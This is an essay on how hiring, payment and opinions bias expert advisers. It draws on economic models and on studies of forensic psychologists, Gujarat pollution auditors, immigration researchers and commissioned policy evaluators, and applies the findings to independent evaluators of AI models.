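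The last column is a problem for the rule. Unless the disagreement is large, the ministry does better by letting the adviser decide than by asking for her advice and deciding for itself. It also does better by wrongly believing that she is neutral than by being suspicious, but only because this has the same effect as letting her decide. She adds ten points to the true figure, and the ministry acts on the inflated figure.

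### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which tends to go to whoever has the information. A ministry that relies on an adviser's information can therefore keep formal authority but lose real authority. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly.

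Suppose, with invented figures, that a minister's own staff work out the options in 20% of cases and an outside adviser does so in 90%. If the minister signs everything, then in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) she approves the adviser's proposal without being able to judge it. If she and the adviser would favour the same option 70% of the time, then in about 22% of cases she signs something she would have rejected had she known more.

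Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority away from the person in charge, including having too many decisions to make and too little time. They point out that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A minister who first sees a safety report the week before a model's release is in much the same position.

More checking would give the minister back some control, but it could also weaken the adviser's incentive to do research. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent gains from his research mainly when the principal hasn't done her own. If her staff worked out the options in 60% of cases instead of 20%, his reward for extra effort would halve, and he would find out less. The model describes hierarchies, where the agent works for the principal, and an outside adviser with a professional reputation to keep up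 may not slacken in this way. The point about approving what one can't judge applies whoever employs the adviser.

### Effort moves toward what someone measures

An adviser who writes a test also influences people who never read her report. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same hours, paying for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores gets less teaching of whatever the test leaves out. Economists had been puzzled that employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who would respond to a bonus. This practice is partly explained by the harm a bonus can do to the neglected tasks, which may outweigh its benefit to the rewarded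 ones.

If the adviser turns the minister's sentence about weapons into a written quiz, the developer's safety team has a reason to work on the quiz questions and spend less time on the help a model might give over weeks of laboratory work. The score improves, but the minister may be no closer to the original goal. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has some influence over which dangers the developer works on.

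A fixed fee can keep the evaluator from favouring whatever the client counts, such as the number of tests finished. It doesn't change the incentive of the developer, who gets permission to release the model if it passes.

### Claims that the client can check

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can say anything because the ministry has no way to check. Much technical advice can be checked, at least in part. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. The results of this second approach are much more favourable to the client.

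Suppose an adviser wants a model released and has a safety score for it from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. If she stays silent, the regulator might assume the average, 3, so she would rather show a 4 or a 5. Silence then implies a score of 1, 2 or 3, so the regulator lowers its guess to 2, and she would now show a 3 as well. The regulator's guess then falls to 1.5, so she would also show a 2. Only with a 1 does she gain nothing by showing her score, so the regulator treats silence as a 1. The regulator therefore learns the score in every case, even though it and the adviser want different things.

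I think this is the theory's best argument for outside advice, and it supports fairly ordinary precautions such as publishing the data. But it holds only if the regulator knows which way the adviser leans and knows that she has a score. If she might never have run the test, an adviser with a low score can stay silent and the regulator can't tell whether she is withholding a result. Agreeing beforehand on which tests to run would solve this problem.

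Requiring the adviser to publish every result would still leave open who chooses the tests. Imagine 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a client that blocks any model with more than a 50% chance of being dangerous. The adviser wants to block more, so she designs a test that flags all 20 dangerous models and 19 of the 80 safe ones. She publishes every result, along with the rate of false alarms. A flagged model has a 51% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 39), which is above the client's threshold, so the client blocks all 39. With a perfect test, it would have blocked only the 20 dangerous ones. The adviser has concealed nothing about the test, and the client has read the results correctly. To do better, the client would have to know that a more accurate test was possible, but it hired the adviser to provide that kind of knowledge.

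In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) reaches a related result for claims that nobody can check. His adviser chooses what to learn, pays to learn it, and then reports all of it. She has little reason to pay for detail that the client won't believe. If the hydrologist can only be credible about "below or above 30%", she may as well do a survey that answers only that question. The client may learn nothing new by demanding that she disclose everything she knows, because her preferences have already affected what she looked into.

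### Asking several advisers

A ministry might also hire a second adviser, and whether this helps depends on which way he leans. Krishna and Morgan consider two experts who both know the facts perfectly and speak in turn, each aware of the other. If both lean the same way, the ministry gains nothing from the one who disagrees with it more. In their example, an expert with b = 1/40 who advises alone leaves the ministry with a typical error of 9.1 points. When an expert with b = 1/9 is added, the error is 15.7 points in the best equilibrium where both have some influence. The ministry does better to listen to the milder expert and ignore the other. This is a reason for caution about panels whose members share one professional outlook, though real experts, unlike these two, also know different things.

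Experts who lean in opposite directions are more useful. Suppose an agronomist who wants less farmland flooded speaks first, and the hydrologist, who still wants ten points more than the ministry, responds. The ministry follows the agronomist's figure unless the hydrologist asks for at least twenty points more. Say the right share is 50%, so the hydrologist wants 60%. If the agronomist says 50%, the least she can get by objecting is 70%, which is no closer to 60%, so she agrees with him. If he says 45%, she can object and get 65%, which she prefers to 45%. He likes 65% even less than 50%, so he tells the truth.

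This works whenever the right share is below 80%. Above that, an objection would require flooding more than all of the farmland, so the ministry settles on 90%. The ministry's typical error is 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.6 when the hydrologist advises alone. The gain disappears if both experts are extremists, who want either all or none of the land flooded regardless of the facts. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2001) add that opposed experts may reveal everything if the client lets them rebut each other.

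Most policy questions have more than one dimension. The ministry has to choose both how much land to flood and how much to pay the farmers, for example. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that several advisers can usually reveal everything they know about such questions, however large their conflict of interest with the client. Roughly, the client relies on each adviser for the part of the question where that adviser has no reason to mislead it, which requires knowing what each adviser wants. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, drop that assumption and limit which policies the client may choose. Whether two advisers can still reveal everything then depends on how their possible biases fit with those limits.

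### What the models leave out

In most of these models the client knows the adviser's bias b, but a real ministry may not know what its hydrologist cares about. Many public bodies ask for declarations of interest, but a declaration can be as strategic as the advice. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) models this strategic behaviour with experts who make unverifiable claims about their own leanings before the client picks one to consult.

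The basic model has a single round, so it also leaves out reputation. An adviser who hopes for more work has a reason to be accurate if the client will eventually learn the truth. But reputation can also make advice worse. Krishna and Morgan describe research on experts who care only about seeming to be right. When these experts speak in turn, they may ignore their own evidence and repeat what earlier experts said. Even an adviser who fully shares the client's goal might withhold a true warning to avoid being mistaken for an alarmist, who would have given the same warning.

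The model's largest omission is professional norms. Its hydrologist would say anything that got more farmland flooded, but many scientists would not. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites experiments in which people avoided lying even when they would have gained from it. The paper assumes that the adviser loses something by lying, which places her between an adviser who can say anything freely and one who can't lie at all.

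An adviser who manages the restraint that Pamuk calls neutrality behaves as if b were zero, and the model predicts that she will report θ, so these results are compatible with neutral advisers. They show what a client loses when an adviser's preferences do affect what she says. The loss can be large even when the disagreement is small and every sentence in the report is true. The models can't be used to determine b for a real adviser, or whether it changes with who pays her. Experimenters have tried to answer the second question by assigning experts to opposing sides.

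## Experiments on experts, auditors and analysts

American courts are a good place to study whether an expert's findings depend on who hired the expert, because each side can hire its own. Some states can keep a sex offender in a mental hospital after his prison sentence ends if they consider him too dangerous to release, and psychologists help the courts decide by scoring him on published rating scales. In real cases from Texas, prosecution experts tended to give the same offender higher risk scores than defence experts did, even when both used the same scale.

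Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible explanations for why experts might favour the side that hires them. Lawyers might pick experts who already lean their way (a selection effect), or experts might move towards whichever side hires them (an allegiance effect). Court records can't show which effect is responsible, because lawyers don't choose their experts at random.

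### Two employers and one set of case files

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) separated the two explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by assigning each expert to a side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders, and misled some into thinking the prosecution had hired them and others into thinking the defence had.

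Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered free training on two rating scales to experts who would return a few weeks later and score files for $100 each. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned. A retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, gave each group a 15-minute talk to match, and left. All the participants then scored the same three offenders from real past cases, and some also scored a fourth. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that only four people guessed that the case was fake, and that the researchers discarded their data. It also mentions hints to participants of future work if the consultation went well.

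The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more to the expert's judgement than the Static-99R. The PCL-R runs from 0 to 40 and requires judgements of character, such as whether someone is "glib" or "superficially charming". The Static-99R relies mostly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides | About 3 points on each of the three main cases | In the same direction but smaller |
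| Pairs of opposing experts in which the prosecution's score was far higher | 29% (more than six points higher) | 18–20% (more than two standard errors higher) |

On the Static-99R, the gap was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size called d:

d = (average score from prosecution experts − average score from defence experts) / standard deviation of scores within a side

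The largest effect size in this experiment was a Cohen's d of 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 80% of the prosecution's experts scored the offender above the average defence expert. It also means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Evaluators usually treat a PCL-R score of 30 or more as a sign that the offender is dangerous, so a gap of three points could put the same man above or below that threshold.

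Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce a gap of more than six points in the prosecution's favour in fewer than 3% of pairs. That figure assumes that experts normally agree closely, and these experts probably didn't. If the differences again follow a bell curve, an average gap of three points and a 29% rate of gaps above six imply that the difference between two opposing experts has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. With that much spread and no allegiance, the prosecution's expert would still give a score more than six points higher in about 13% of pairs. So allegiance accounts for roughly half of these large gaps, and ordinary disagreement between experts for the rest.

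### Why the more subjective scale moved more

The larger effect on the PCL-R suggests that experts can favour their side more easily when a scale asks for more judgement. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* explains that it is harder for experts to disagree about an offender's age than about what it means that he was friendly to prison staff. A defence expert who reads about his friendliness can see ordinary politeness, while a prosecution expert sees superficial charm.

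Even with a stricter scale, experts still have to explain what a score means. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues of 109 experts who evaluate sex offenders for the courts. Experts can turn a Static-99R score into a predicted rate of reoffending by comparing the offender with one of several reference groups, which give different rates. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour the reporting methods that convey the lowest risk. The survey can't show whether experts adapted to the side that hired them or were hired because they already favoured those methods, but it shows that experts using the stricter scale can still choose how to present the risk to the court.

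A neutral pathologist could apply her client's view of which error is worse to borderline slides, but she would say in her report whose view she had applied. A defender of the neutral adviser rule might say that the experts in the experiment were also applying their client's view. Perhaps the defence's experts resolved doubtful items in the offender's favour because the defence would consider a false alarm the worse mistake. But a score of 27 on a published scale looks like a measurement, and nobody in court would know that the same evidence might have produced a 30.

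The experts don't seem to have recognised their own allegiance. After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. The participants accepted that allegiance exists but thought that other people were at risk. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older and younger experts suspected each other. The gap in scores between the two sides was unrelated to experience, specialty or attitudes towards sex offenders. Asking experts to declare their biases will therefore probably not reveal this one.

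The experiment had no group working for a neutral court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Participants worked from paper files and never had to defend a score under cross-examination, and expecting to do so might have made them more careful. On the other hand, real experts spend far more time with the lawyers who hire them than the 15 minutes participants had.

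Results also vary with the task. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, mock experts judged the credibility of a witness's statement. The side that hired them made no statistically significant difference to their credibility ratings, but those working for the defence paid more attention to reasons for doubting the statement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The forensic experiment changed only what experts believed about their employer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed who actually chose and paid the expert.

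Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The government sets the pollution limits and the report format. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends its findings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The auditor therefore has no say in the objectives and little in the method.

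The scheme required audit teams to have technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

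The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
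- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the honesty of audits under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at factories still audited that way. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it wasn't. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, at about 6%.

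Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and the result held when each firm was compared only with itself. The same auditors reported more truthfully at the factories that hadn't chosen them. Much as in the forensic experiment, this rules out the possibility that the improvement came from selecting different auditors.

The factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up. Those factories had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. This is a stronger result than a change in reporting alone, and few studies of advisers can trace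 the effect of better information on the outcome the government cared about.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less than the full effect, or none of it. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could simply pocket the higher pay. If they were checked but not randomly assigned to factories, they would still have a reason to be lenient, because factories would prefer to hire lenient auditors. The researchers have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

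Some of the auditors in Gujarat had probably invented readings, while the forensic psychologists seem to have believed in their own scores. Random checks work well against invention, because a second team can measure the true pollution level. They would work less well for a judgement such as whether an offender is charming, where a second expert might honestly disagree. Each audit report also has to recommend ways to control pollution, but the bonus covered only the readings, so it could have drawn effort away from the recommendations, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

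### Researchers with different views on immigration

In both of these experiments, somebody else had an interest in the answer. An adviser with no client to please may still have political opinions, which the neutral adviser rule is also meant to keep out of the advice. A large social science study let researchers look for the influence of such opinions.

In 2018, Nate Breznau and two colleagues invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, and 158 researchers in 71 teams took part. Before seeing any data, they indicated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether their country should toughen or relax its immigration laws. Each team then reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect, and extended it as it thought best. All the teams had the same survey data and immigration figures.

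Together they submitted 1,253 statistical models. Each model estimates how much the probability that someone supports a programme changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates cluster around zero but vary by team. A tenth of them are drops of more than 7.1 percentage points, and another tenth are rises of more than 5.2.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) compared these estimates with the researchers' opinions. They counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6 and, in nearly all cases, as anti-immigration if at least one had answered 1 or 2.

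| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | +0.014 |
| Large and statistically significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large and statistically significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages are in the order expected if opinions mattered, but the two ends differ by only 0.033. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size, statistical skill and experience of the topic, the gap grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, 95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15).

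They also claim to have found how opinions affected the results. They looked at five choices each team had to make: whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one measure, whether to count immigrants already in the country or new arrivals, whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years, whether to include every available country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. For each combination of choices, they averaged the estimates from all the models that used it. The combinations chosen by pro-immigration teams produced averages 0.058 higher than those chosen by anti-immigration teams, which is 68% of 0.085. With a different measure of the teams' opinions, the share was 54%.

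No single choice had much effect. For example, pro-immigration teams included all available countries in 24.5% of their models, and anti-immigration teams did so in 23.9%. A client who reviewed the report one decision at a time would have found nothing odd.

The two-thirds figure is probably too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. For those combinations, the average comes only from teams on one side, so it would match their results even if the choices had caused none of the difference.

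Breznau's original study had concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences in their results. Borjas and Breznau say this was because the earlier analysis held the teams' design choices constant. If opinions affect results through those choices, holding the choices constant removes the effect the analysis was looking for. Their point about method is fair, but it doesn't establish that the effect exists.

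### The dispute over the immigration result

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. The adjusted analysis sorted teams by their mix of disciplines and compared teams within each category, so a team alone in its category did not affect the estimate for opinions. This excluded four teams, with 80 estimates between them, whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the coding, the effect of opinions was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as Breznau's original study had.

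*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post that quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's comment at length, explains a second objection. The link between opinions and results is weak and becomes clear only after the analysis adjusts for disciplines. Borjas and Breznau's own *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* confirm this. With no adjustments and equal weight for each team, the gap is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which isn't statistically significant. An adjustment can uncover a real effect, but Auspurg and Brüderl say that this is rare and needs a reason, and that the paper doesn't explain why differences between disciplines would have hidden one. Borjas and Breznau do justify the adjustment in general terms, saying that disciplines teach different methods and may also attract people with different politics.

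Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). They call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no need to change their conclusions, though they point out that they had already acknowledged the small sample. In another version of the reply, they add that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which they take as a sign that the critics may be biased themselves.

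Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of opinions significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant positive effect in three, all of which were the original analysis or close variants of it. These counts don't settle which side is right, because each side chose which versions to include. The data were meant to explain why researchers can get opposite answers from the same data, and these two pairs have now done the same.

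Even if the original analysis is right, the evidence is weak. Nobody could assign researchers their opinions at random, so something else that differs between the teams might explain the gap. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and some of those may have had just one member with that view. Researchers may also have hidden unpopular opinions, since they knew the organisers would see their answers. A reader commented under the newsletter post that it isn't obvious which result a supporter of immigration would want. Some libertarians like immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes. Borjas and Breznau call their findings exploratory.

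Analysts given the same data can reach widely different results, and their opinions needn't be the cause. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, re-examined an earlier project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They concluded that the teams' answers differed mainly because the question was unclear. Likewise, if a client's objective is loosely worded, two advisers with identical politics could return different answers because they filled in the missing details differently.

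There is better experimental evidence that researchers' politics affect how they judge other people's work. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that were identical except for the conclusion. In one, student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher well-being than other students, and in the other it was lower. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript higher when it favoured the activists. A more recent experiment with Norwegian researchers, on a made-up study of majority and minority groups, had a similar result. Both experiments assigned the conclusion at random, so the quality of the manuscript can't explain the difference. However, they tested how researchers review a conclusion they are shown, and an adviser has to produce one.

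Research on psychotherapy comes closer to an adviser's work. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* pooled 240 trials and found that a treatment's apparent benefit, measured as an odds ratio, was about 31% larger where the investigators personally believed in it (95% interval 3% to 66%). The trials randomized patients but not investigators' beliefs, and investigators may believe in a therapy because they are good at it, in which case their patients really would do better.

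### Applying the results to AI evaluators

The evidence that hiring and payment affect findings is much stronger than the evidence that private political views do. The forensic and Gujarat researchers randomly assigned the side or the payment arrangement, and both found large effects among qualified people doing a task that someone else had specified. In the forensic experiment, participants' own attitudes towards sex offenders made no detectable difference, while a short talk from a stranger did. This is some reason to worry about an AI evaluator's contract before its staff's opinions, though a client can measure a contract's effect more easily than an opinion's, and so is more likely to find it.

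None of these studies tested AI evaluators, so the findings may or may not apply to them. An AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in a similar position to a factory under Gujarat's old rules. But the developer may also want an accurate result, because a dangerous model could harm its business, whereas the factories mostly wanted a report that would satisfy the regulator. Evaluators who publish their methods also face criticism from other specialists, which the auditors rarely did.

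Evaluators often have more freedom than any of these experts had. The psychologists used published scales, the auditors measured against legal limits, and the immigration researchers all started from the same data. When an evaluator chooses the test, the comparison and the pass mark, a preference could affect the result at more points. The difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R suggests that preferences have a larger effect when there is more room for judgement.

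A direct test could copy the forensic experiment. Researchers could give several dozen evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, telling some that the developer had hired them and others that a government had. They could add a group with no client to see which of the other groups' judgments had shifted. They could also give half of each group a strict scoring guide to measure how much of the gap between the groups it removes.

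## Surveys of commissioned researchers and studies of their reports

Real clients stay in touch with researchers for months, unlike the lawyer in the forensic experiment. They help plan the research, comment on drafts and decide whether to offer more work. Several teams have surveyed researchers about how clients use these opportunities. Most respondents evaluate public programmes, reporting on whether a policy works and how to improve it.

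### Research for British government departments

*Evaluation under contract. Government pressure and the production of policy research* (LSE GV314 Group, 2014) reports a survey of academics who had recently done government-commissioned research in Britain. The group, made up of staff and students on an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics, found 215 reports of such research published since 2005. It emailed the academics among their authors, along with others whose university pages mentioned similar work. Just over 200 replied, a response rate of 57%.

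A department could avoid embarrassment by evaluating only safe policies. Of the academics, 49% disagreed that government often takes the risk of commissioning research that might reveal shortcomings, and 31% agreed. Judging by the reports, departments seem to have been only mildly cautious. About 71% of the reports dealt with pilot projects or policies less than three years old, so departments were mostly checking their own recent work. Only 22% avoided judging whether the policy had succeeded.

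The group then asked about the academics' most recent project, including whether the final report broadly supported the government's policy.

| Stage | What happened | Share of projects | Reports that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The department set the precise questions | 45% | 50% |
| Design | The department and the researchers set them together | 26% | 57% |
| Design | The department left them to the researchers | 27% | 23% |
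| Conduct | Officials were in contact too much | 17% | 40% |
| Conduct | Officials were in contact about the right amount | 73% | 48% |
| Writing up | Officials asked for no substantial changes | 46% | 46% |
| Writing up | Officials asked for substantial changes | 52% | About 45% |

The only large difference is at the design stage. Reports were more than twice as likely to support the policy when the department had influenced the questions, a gap that would rarely arise by chance alone (p < 0.001). One respondent had run an experiment in which officials refused to allow a comparison with a realistic control group. Another said that officials had replaced the whole sample of case studies with one that gave more weight to people who sympathised with the policy. In these cases the client made the kinds of choices that an evaluator has to make when turning a minister's sentence about weapons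 into a pass mark.

Nobody assigned these projects at random, though. Departments may write detailed questions for programmes they understand well and that work. Academics who set their own questions may look for faults because they dislike the policy or because a critical finding is more interesting. The gap could come partly from the researchers' preferences, and the survey results don't establish whether 23% is too low, 50% is too high, or both.

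The academics had few complaints about officials' behaviour during the research, but many about the drafting of the report. One described an official who insisted on a set of figures because he thought they would make the programme look better, then wanted them taken out because they didn't. The official's team emailed and phoned four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the executive summary.

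When officials asked for substantial changes, 5% of researchers refused, 20% complied and 74% compromised. Many wrote that they gave way on wording but not on substance. The group concludes that academics mostly resisted, since reports that drew such requests ended up no more supportive than the rest. But officials presumably object mainly to critical drafts, so if their requests had no effect, those reports should have ended up less supportive than the rest, and they didn't. Researchers may well have softened some drafts, but the group had no drafts to compare with the final versions.

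The academics also have reputations to protect, so they have a reason to say they resist pressure. The group left out commercial researchers, none of whom had replied to its early approaches. It also drew most of its sample from published reports, so it probably missed many that departments had suppressed. Edward Page, who teaches the course, thinks the pressure would be much stronger without the research managers who stand between academics and the officials responsible for a policy.

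### Evaluators in four countries, and their clients

Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of the 37% who responded, 42% had faced pressure to misrepresent their findings, and 70% of those had faced it more than once. The pressure was usually to make the results look better than the evaluator thought they were. Respondents believed the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of these episodes.

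People who have faced pressure may be more willing to answer a survey about it. If none of the members who did not respond had faced pressure, the true figure would be about 16% instead of 42%, and if all of them had, it would be about 79%. The answers are also old, since Morris presented results from the survey at a conference in 2009 (Morris, 2009).

Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017), in *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?*, compared surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the main source of pressure was the person who commissioned the evaluation. German evaluators seemed to face more pressure than the others but were no more likely to give in. According to Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), 49% of the German evaluators had experienced pressure more than once. The equivalent figure is about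 29% for the Americans (70% of 42%) and about 45% for the Swiss.

Pleger and Sager (2016) report the Swiss figures in *Don't tell me cause it hurts*. They also found that evaluators faced pressure more often when judging a programme's results than when helping to improve it. Deciding whether an AI model has passed a safety test is closer to judging results.

Some clients admit to asking evaluators to change their reports. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, emailed more than 56,000 addresses in the United States to find people who had commissioned evaluations, and ended up with 62. Only 27 answered the questions about particular requests. Of these, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase a judgement, 8 had asked for something to be left out, and 7 had asked for a more positive presentation. The sample is too small to show how common such requests are.

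None of the 32 American clients who answered the question could recall an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure, and in an earlier Swiss survey only one of 39 clients could. Clients may not realise that evaluators feel pressured, and evaluators have good reason not to tell them. Four of 18 American clients said they had ruled out an evaluator for future work because of a disappointing evaluation.

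The two sides may also mean different things by pressure. Schmidli and colleagues classify a request for a more positive presentation as destructive, but they accept that such a request sometimes corrects a factual error. The LSE group found that only 30 of 173 British academics had met no pressure, but its definition of pressure included a department's involvement in setting the research questions, which the neutral adviser rule allows.

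### Praise and criticism in United Nations reports

Studying the reports themselves provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or candour. Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner (2023), in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, collected 1,082 evaluation reports published between 2012 and 2020 by nine organisations in the United Nations system. Central evaluation units commissioned some of the reports, while operating units, such as country offices, commissioned others about their own work.

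The researchers used a language model to sort nearly a million sentences into positive judgements, negative judgements and neutral description. The model classified about 89% of sentences correctly. They then calculated how favourable each report was:

share positive = positive sentences / (positive sentences + negative sentences)

In the executive summaries, an average of 55% of judgements were positive when an operating unit had commissioned the report, compared with 46% when the central unit had. The gap was still nine percentage points after the researchers allowed for differences between organisations and between years. A typical summary contains about 60 judgements, so the gap amounts to five or six more positive ones. In the main text, the gap was only 4.8 points. Officials told the researchers that policymakers usually can't read the whole report, so a client who wants to make a good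 impression gains most by influencing the summary. The British official who got his figures removed from the summary may have reasoned the same way.

Operating units may commission evaluations of better programmes than central units do. A country office can choose a project that it knows went well, while a central unit may examine a strategy for the whole organisation, which is harder to carry out. When the researchers adjusted for the type of activity and for each organisation's size, performance and autonomy, the gap in the summaries fell to 4.9 points (standard error 1.8). That analysis no longer compared reports only within the same organisation, so the fall may have more than one cause. The researchers call the gap a bias, but they had no independent measure of how good the programmes were, so some of the extra praise may have been deserved.

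Eckhard and colleagues also expected more favourable reports where an organisation's own managers, rather than its member states, controlled the evaluation unit's budget, agenda and choice of head. Reports averaged 54% positive under managers and 51% under member states. After adjustment, reports under managers were 3 points less positive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −10 to +4). With only nine organisations, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, moving control of the budget may achieve little if the unit under review still commissions the report. The researchers in Gujarat similarly thought that paying auditors from a central fund would work only alongside their other changes.

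### The Dutch justice ministry's research centre

Alleged pressure on the WODC, a research centre inside the Dutch justice ministry but formally independent of it, led to three official inquiries. The centre publishes about 90 reports a year and commissions outside researchers to do most of the work. In December 2017, the television programme Nieuwsuur alleged that the centre's researchers had rewritten questions and altered unwelcome conclusions at officials' request, so that the findings would support the ministry's soft drugs policy. DutchNews' *Justice ministry research chief quits after report on whistleblower failings* (2018) reports that the centre's head resigned after the first inquiry criticised how he and the ministry's secretary general had handled a whistleblower's complaint.

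The second inquiry examined three of the centre's reports on drug policy. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2018), the minister told parliament that the committee had found the research honest, careful and reliable, with no sign that anyone had steered its results. The committee also found three incidents of improper influence, one in the bidding for a contract and two during the research, but judged that they hadn't made the reports less reliable.

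The third inquiry looked at the centre's work more widely, and *Policy research under pressure* presents its evidence, including a survey of 673 researchers, officials and members of the committees that supervise each study. Of the centre's researchers, 29.4% reported unwanted influence from officials in the previous two years. The questionnaire defined this as pressure strong enough to make a researcher change a study's design or outcome against their convictions. Yet only 3% said they had changed results for policy reasons. Either most of the changes were to the design, or many people reported pressure that did not meet the definition.

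Other people reported more changes than the centre's researchers admitted. About 9% of outside researchers and 10% of former committee members said they had seen the centre's researchers alter reports for policy reasons. The centre's researchers may have underreported changes to protect their reputations, but several people can witness the same incident, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

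The ministry could also mislead the public without changing a report. One of its press releases claimed that a new approach to serious crime had reduced reoffending, although the centre's researchers had found no such link.

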